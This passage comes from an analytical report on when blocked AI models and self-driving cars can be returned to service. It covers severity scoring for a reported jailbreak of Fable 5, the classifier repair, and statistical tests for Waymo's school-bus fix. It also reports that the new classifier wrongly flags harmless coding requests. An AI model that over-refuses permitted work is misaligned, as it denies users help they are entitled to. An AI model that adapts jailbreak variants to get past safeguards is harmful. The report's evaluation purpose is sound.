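Suppose each level of the scale is five times as serious as the one below, so that CJS-1 represents 1 unit of harm, CJS-2 represents 5, CJS-3 represents 25 and CJS-4 represents 125. A finding rated CJS-0 does no harm by itself. If there is a 4 percent chance that attackers could develop it into a CJS-4 jailbreak before the developer fixes it, the expected harm is

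$$0.04 \times 125 = 5$$

which is the same as for a confirmed CJS-2. The rule that stops the scoring at zero capability gain would hide this risk completely.

Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a level at their discretion. The reasons it lists include an especially dangerous output, a weakness that can't be fixed quickly, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other known ones. The list does not include the chance that a narrow finding will lead to a broader one, although Anthropic says other reasons are possible. An assessor could estimate that chance by varying the technique and trying it on harder tasks. For Amazon's finding, such a test would have addressed the administration's worry better than a comparison on easy flaws.

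Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, points out that the draft also doesn't score what the jailbroken model can do or whether attackers are actually using the technique. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in one that answers customers' questions. Software security had the same problem with CVSS, and the newsletter cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Security teams now also use a system that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. Jailbreaks have no equivalent yet, and one would be hard to build because people who successfully misuse a chatbot rarely report it.

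### The proposals from CNAS and the Frontier Model Forum

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality covers whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field or for many across several fields. Unlocks covers how dangerous the resulting content is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere. Diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. These three overlap heavily with Anthropic's axes, but the fourth, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single question from one that lasts through a conversation or a long task carried out by an agent. Depth would reflect the UK institute's progress in its two extra days, but Anthropic's axes capture it only indirectly.

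CNAS gives no scores or thresholds, so two officials could agree about all four axes and still choose different responses. Its main contribution is a procedure in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive each report, reproduce the attack "and its variants", test it on models from across the industry and then assess the severity. Testing variants is a practical way to find out whether a narrow jailbreak is a sign of a broader one. The response would depend on the result, and could range from patching the jailbreak to allowing access only to users with verified identities or cutting off the public entirely. In June the government went almost straight to cutting off the public.

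In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed a rating system that also resembles CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Those criteria closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft, which suggests developers are converging on what to measure.

They have not settled who should do the measuring. Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility. It would prefer an established security organisation such as OWASP, which is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The Amazon case supports that objection, because the rating would have depended almost entirely on whether weaker models could do the same tasks, and the only detailed published results came from Anthropic.

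## Deciding when a block can be lifted

A block usually ends when the developer announces a repair, and somebody must then judge whether the repair works. Rerunning the staged failure that led to the block is a good first check. The Tesla in Austin failed all eight of its runs, so its failure rate in that set-up is at least 69 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an unchanged car would pass three reruns in a row at most 3 percent of the time, so three clean reruns would be good evidence of a change. A failure that occurs once in 50 runs is a much poorer check, because an unrepaired car would pass three reruns 94 percent of the time.

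Reruns without failures don't show what the developer changed. Tesla could change its software to recognise a school bus's flashing lights anywhere, or only to stop at one street corner in Austin, and it would pass the reruns either way. A developer can make a narrow repair without cheating, because engineers work from the recordings they have, and the easiest change that corrects those cases may leave the cause in place.

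### How many clean runs to ask for

Solving the equation behind the rule of three for *n* gives the number of independent clean runs needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below *p*:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Claim about the conditional failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
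| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

A good repair can fail this test by bad luck. If the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, a tenth of the limit in the bottom row, the system still has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. The tester can allow for this by planning 473 runs from the start and accepting one failure. But the tester can't start again after each failure and report only the clean series. A car that fails in 5 percent of runs has about an even chance of completing 59 clean runs in a row at least once in 14 attempts.

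The number of runs also has to reflect how often the original fault occurred. One earlier estimate was that Waymo's cars passed 0.6 percent of the stopped school buses they met. At that rate, unrepaired cars would get through 59 ordinary encounters without a failure 70 percent of the time, and through 299 about 17 percent of the time. Engineers can learn more from each run by recreating the trigger, for example by replaying the sensor recordings of real violations through the new software.

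### Unseen cases and new harm

The 299 runs support a claim about school buses in general only if they vary the bus, the street, the light, the traffic and the direction of approach. Someone other than the developer should choose many of the test cases and keep them secret until the test. Once the developer has studied a failure in a secret case, that case can no longer show whether the repair works on unfamiliar ones, so the next round needs new cases.

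Some of the runs should test whether the car goes when it should. A car that stopped for a school bus and never moved again would pass every test of stopping. This is a concern with Waymo's repair because, according to the company's recall report to NHTSA, the update gave waiting for a school bus priority over the feature that keeps its cars from blocking other vehicles. Testers should check whether the updated cars block other vehicles more often.

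On 1 March 2026, for example, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, and the ambulance had to take another route (Texas Tribune, 2026). A police officer moved the car within two minutes, and officials said the delay did not significantly affect the response. Nobody has linked the incident to the school bus update.

### Austin after the November update

Waymo's monitoring caught the first known case of the fault on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo gradually installed the fix on cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it called successful validation. The recall report doesn't describe the tests.

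Austin ISD soon complained that the update wasn't working. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weaker evidence against the update than they seem, because FOX 7 Austin reported that all 19 violations happened by 14 November. The five therefore fell within the rollout, and the cars involved may still have had the old software.

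Waymo could clear this up by publishing the software version for each car. Suppose half of the driving in those days was on the new version. If all five cars had the old one, that would be evidence that the repair worked, since a useless update would produce that result only 3 percent of the time.

The later violations are harder to dismiss. The district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News, and had issued 25 tickets by early March, according to The Texas Tribune. Another Waymo passed a bus on 25 March (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). That makes about seven violations in the roughly 15 school weeks after the rollout, or 0.5 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before it. The rate fell by about 70 percent, though with counts this small the true fall could be anywhere from 25 to 90 percent. So the update probably helped,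 but it did not stop the cars from passing buses.

After almost a year without reaching a verdict, NHTSA on 6 November 2026 opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall repair was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That alone doesn't show the update failed, because the period after it was several times longer than the period before, and Waymo had begun driving in San Antonio, Dallas and Houston.

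The agency's count doesn't match the public ones, either. Austin counted 19 violations before the rollout ended and about seven after. Atlanta schools recorded six more, but even if all six came after the rollout, most of the violations would still have come before it ended. NHTSA must know of later incidents that nobody has published, or have left out some of the earlier ones. It marked its totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate a rate from them.

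Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). By the rule of three, no citations in the roughly 20 school weeks between then and early November gives an upper bound of 0.15 a week in Austin, a tenth of the rate before the update, provided the district's cameras and the amount Waymo drives there stayed much the same. If the claim is correct, the cars had improved a great deal by the autumn. But this would be evidence for whatever Waymo changed by the spring, not for the update the previous November, because violations continued for four months after that update.

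### A wrong answer from Michigan

Investigators have published a detailed account of only one of the later violations. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo met a school bus coming the other way on East Oltorf Street in Austin. According to the preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars in unclear situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

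The November update was for cars that set off again because the software classified them as being in the way. This car stopped, requested advice from an agent and moved off after getting the wrong answer. Engineers who tested the software alone, with a bus parked on a track, could have watched the car stop and recorded a pass. To catch this failure, they would have had to include the agent, the video the agent sees and the rule that lets one answer send the car past flashing lights. The software probably played a part too, because the car would not have needed advice if the software had identified the lights with confidence.

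Suppose the software asks for help at one stopped bus in ten, and the agents answer wrongly 2 percent of the time. The cars will then pass 0.2 percent of stopped buses even if the software makes no mistakes, and improving its driving won't lower that figure unless it also asks for help less often. Waymo could measure the agents' error rate by adding unannounced recordings of stopped buses to their normal shifts. If the agents answered 299 of these correctly in a row, their error rate would be below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

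The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this violation or of the others in Austin, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Until then, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the remaining violations came from remote agents, remnants of the original fault or something else, so nobody can say which repair to test.

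### What "over 99 percent" covers

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 with a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique, not jailbreaks in general or new versions of the technique that someone might write after finding that the original no longer works.

Anthropic hasn't published how many cases it tried or how much they varied. If it tried 299 independent cases and blocked them all, it could claim a blocking rate above 99 percent with 95 percent confidence. If one got through, it would have needed 473 cases to make the same claim.

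The remaining cases may not matter much. Anthropic writes that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. An outside expert could check that judgement by reading the answers. The cases matter more if they come from particular wordings, which an attacker could reuse, than if they are random. Anthropic notifies users when it blocks a request, which is fair to honest users but also shows an attacker which wordings to discard.

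A better way to test the cause would be to give the technique to people who know nothing about the new classifier and ask them to adapt it to both the original tasks and harder ones. Government researchers at CAISI may have done this when they tested the new safeguards, but Anthropic's account includes only their favourable conclusion.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive even before the change, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 uses the technique, and the new classifier flags one additional harmless request in 100. It would block about 100 additional harmless requests for every real attempt. These users would still get an answer, but from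 the weaker Opus 4.8. That trade-off may be reasonable, but to judge it, readers would need results from running the same ordinary requests through the old and new classifiers.

### Lifting a block in stages

The district demanded that Waymo's cars in Austin stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until the company could "guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law". Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to, but did not tell it to. Waymo refused the district's demand, and nobody ordered it to comply. In December the company said it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

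The district's restriction was sensible because it applied to the cars only during the hours when the buses ran. Its condition for lifting the restriction was poor, because no number of clean runs can guarantee that a car will never fail. The table lists conditions that a developer could meet.

| Stage | Cars that pass school buses | A jailbroken chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | Replay every recorded violation on the new software | Repeat the reported technique on the original requests |
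| Varied tests | 299 clean runs that an outside tester chooses, with remote agents taking part, plus runs in which the car should go | New versions of the technique and harder tasks, plus ordinary requests to count false alarms |
| Limited release | Some of the cars return during school bus hours, with an employee at the wheel | Known organisations get access, or everyone does while an older model handles the risky topic |
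| Monitoring | Count encounters and violations for each software version, and check them against bus cameras | Count blocked attempts, outside reports and harmful answers in a sample of conversations |
| Trigger for stopping again | A set number of violations, or any injury | Any confirmed variant that gives help weaker models can't |

The number of violations that should trigger another block depends on whether it is worse to block acceptable cars or to leave unacceptable ones on the road. Suppose a regulator would accept one violation per 1,000 stopped buses but not one per 100, and the limited release lasts for 500 encounters. At the acceptable rate, the cars would commit 0.5 violations on average, and at the unacceptable rate they would commit five.

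| Stop the cars after | Chance of stopping acceptable cars | Chance of stopping unacceptable cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 violation | 39% | 99% |
| 2 violations | 9% | 96% |
| 3 violations | 1% | 88% |

Stopping after two violations is a reasonable compromise. If the employee at the wheel has to brake for a bus, that should count as a violation, or the software will look safer than it is. The release also needs enough cars to finish. If Waymo's whole Austin fleet met 80 to 800 stopped buses a week, as estimated earlier, a tenth of the cars would need from six weeks to more than a year to meet 500.

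The government approved the return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic planned to extend access to more partners later. Anthropic's other model, Fable 5, returned on 1 July to users worldwide on the company's own services, with the big cloud platforms to follow. Anthropic also opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

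Anthropic's plan for the next serious jailbreak is less complete. The company promised to start mitigations immediately for the most severe kind, and its example is a jailbreak already being used to devastate power grids or banks. Starting only after such damage has begun is too late. Anthropic also didn't mention in its announcement any finding that would result in Fable 5 going offline again.

The parties should agree on the trigger before the release, when neither side knows what the count will be. By mid-January, Waymo's cars had committed five more violations than the district had counted in November. The district took them as proof that the update had failed, while Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement". Both positions were reasonable because the violations had become rarer but had not stopped, and nobody had decided in November how many would be too many.
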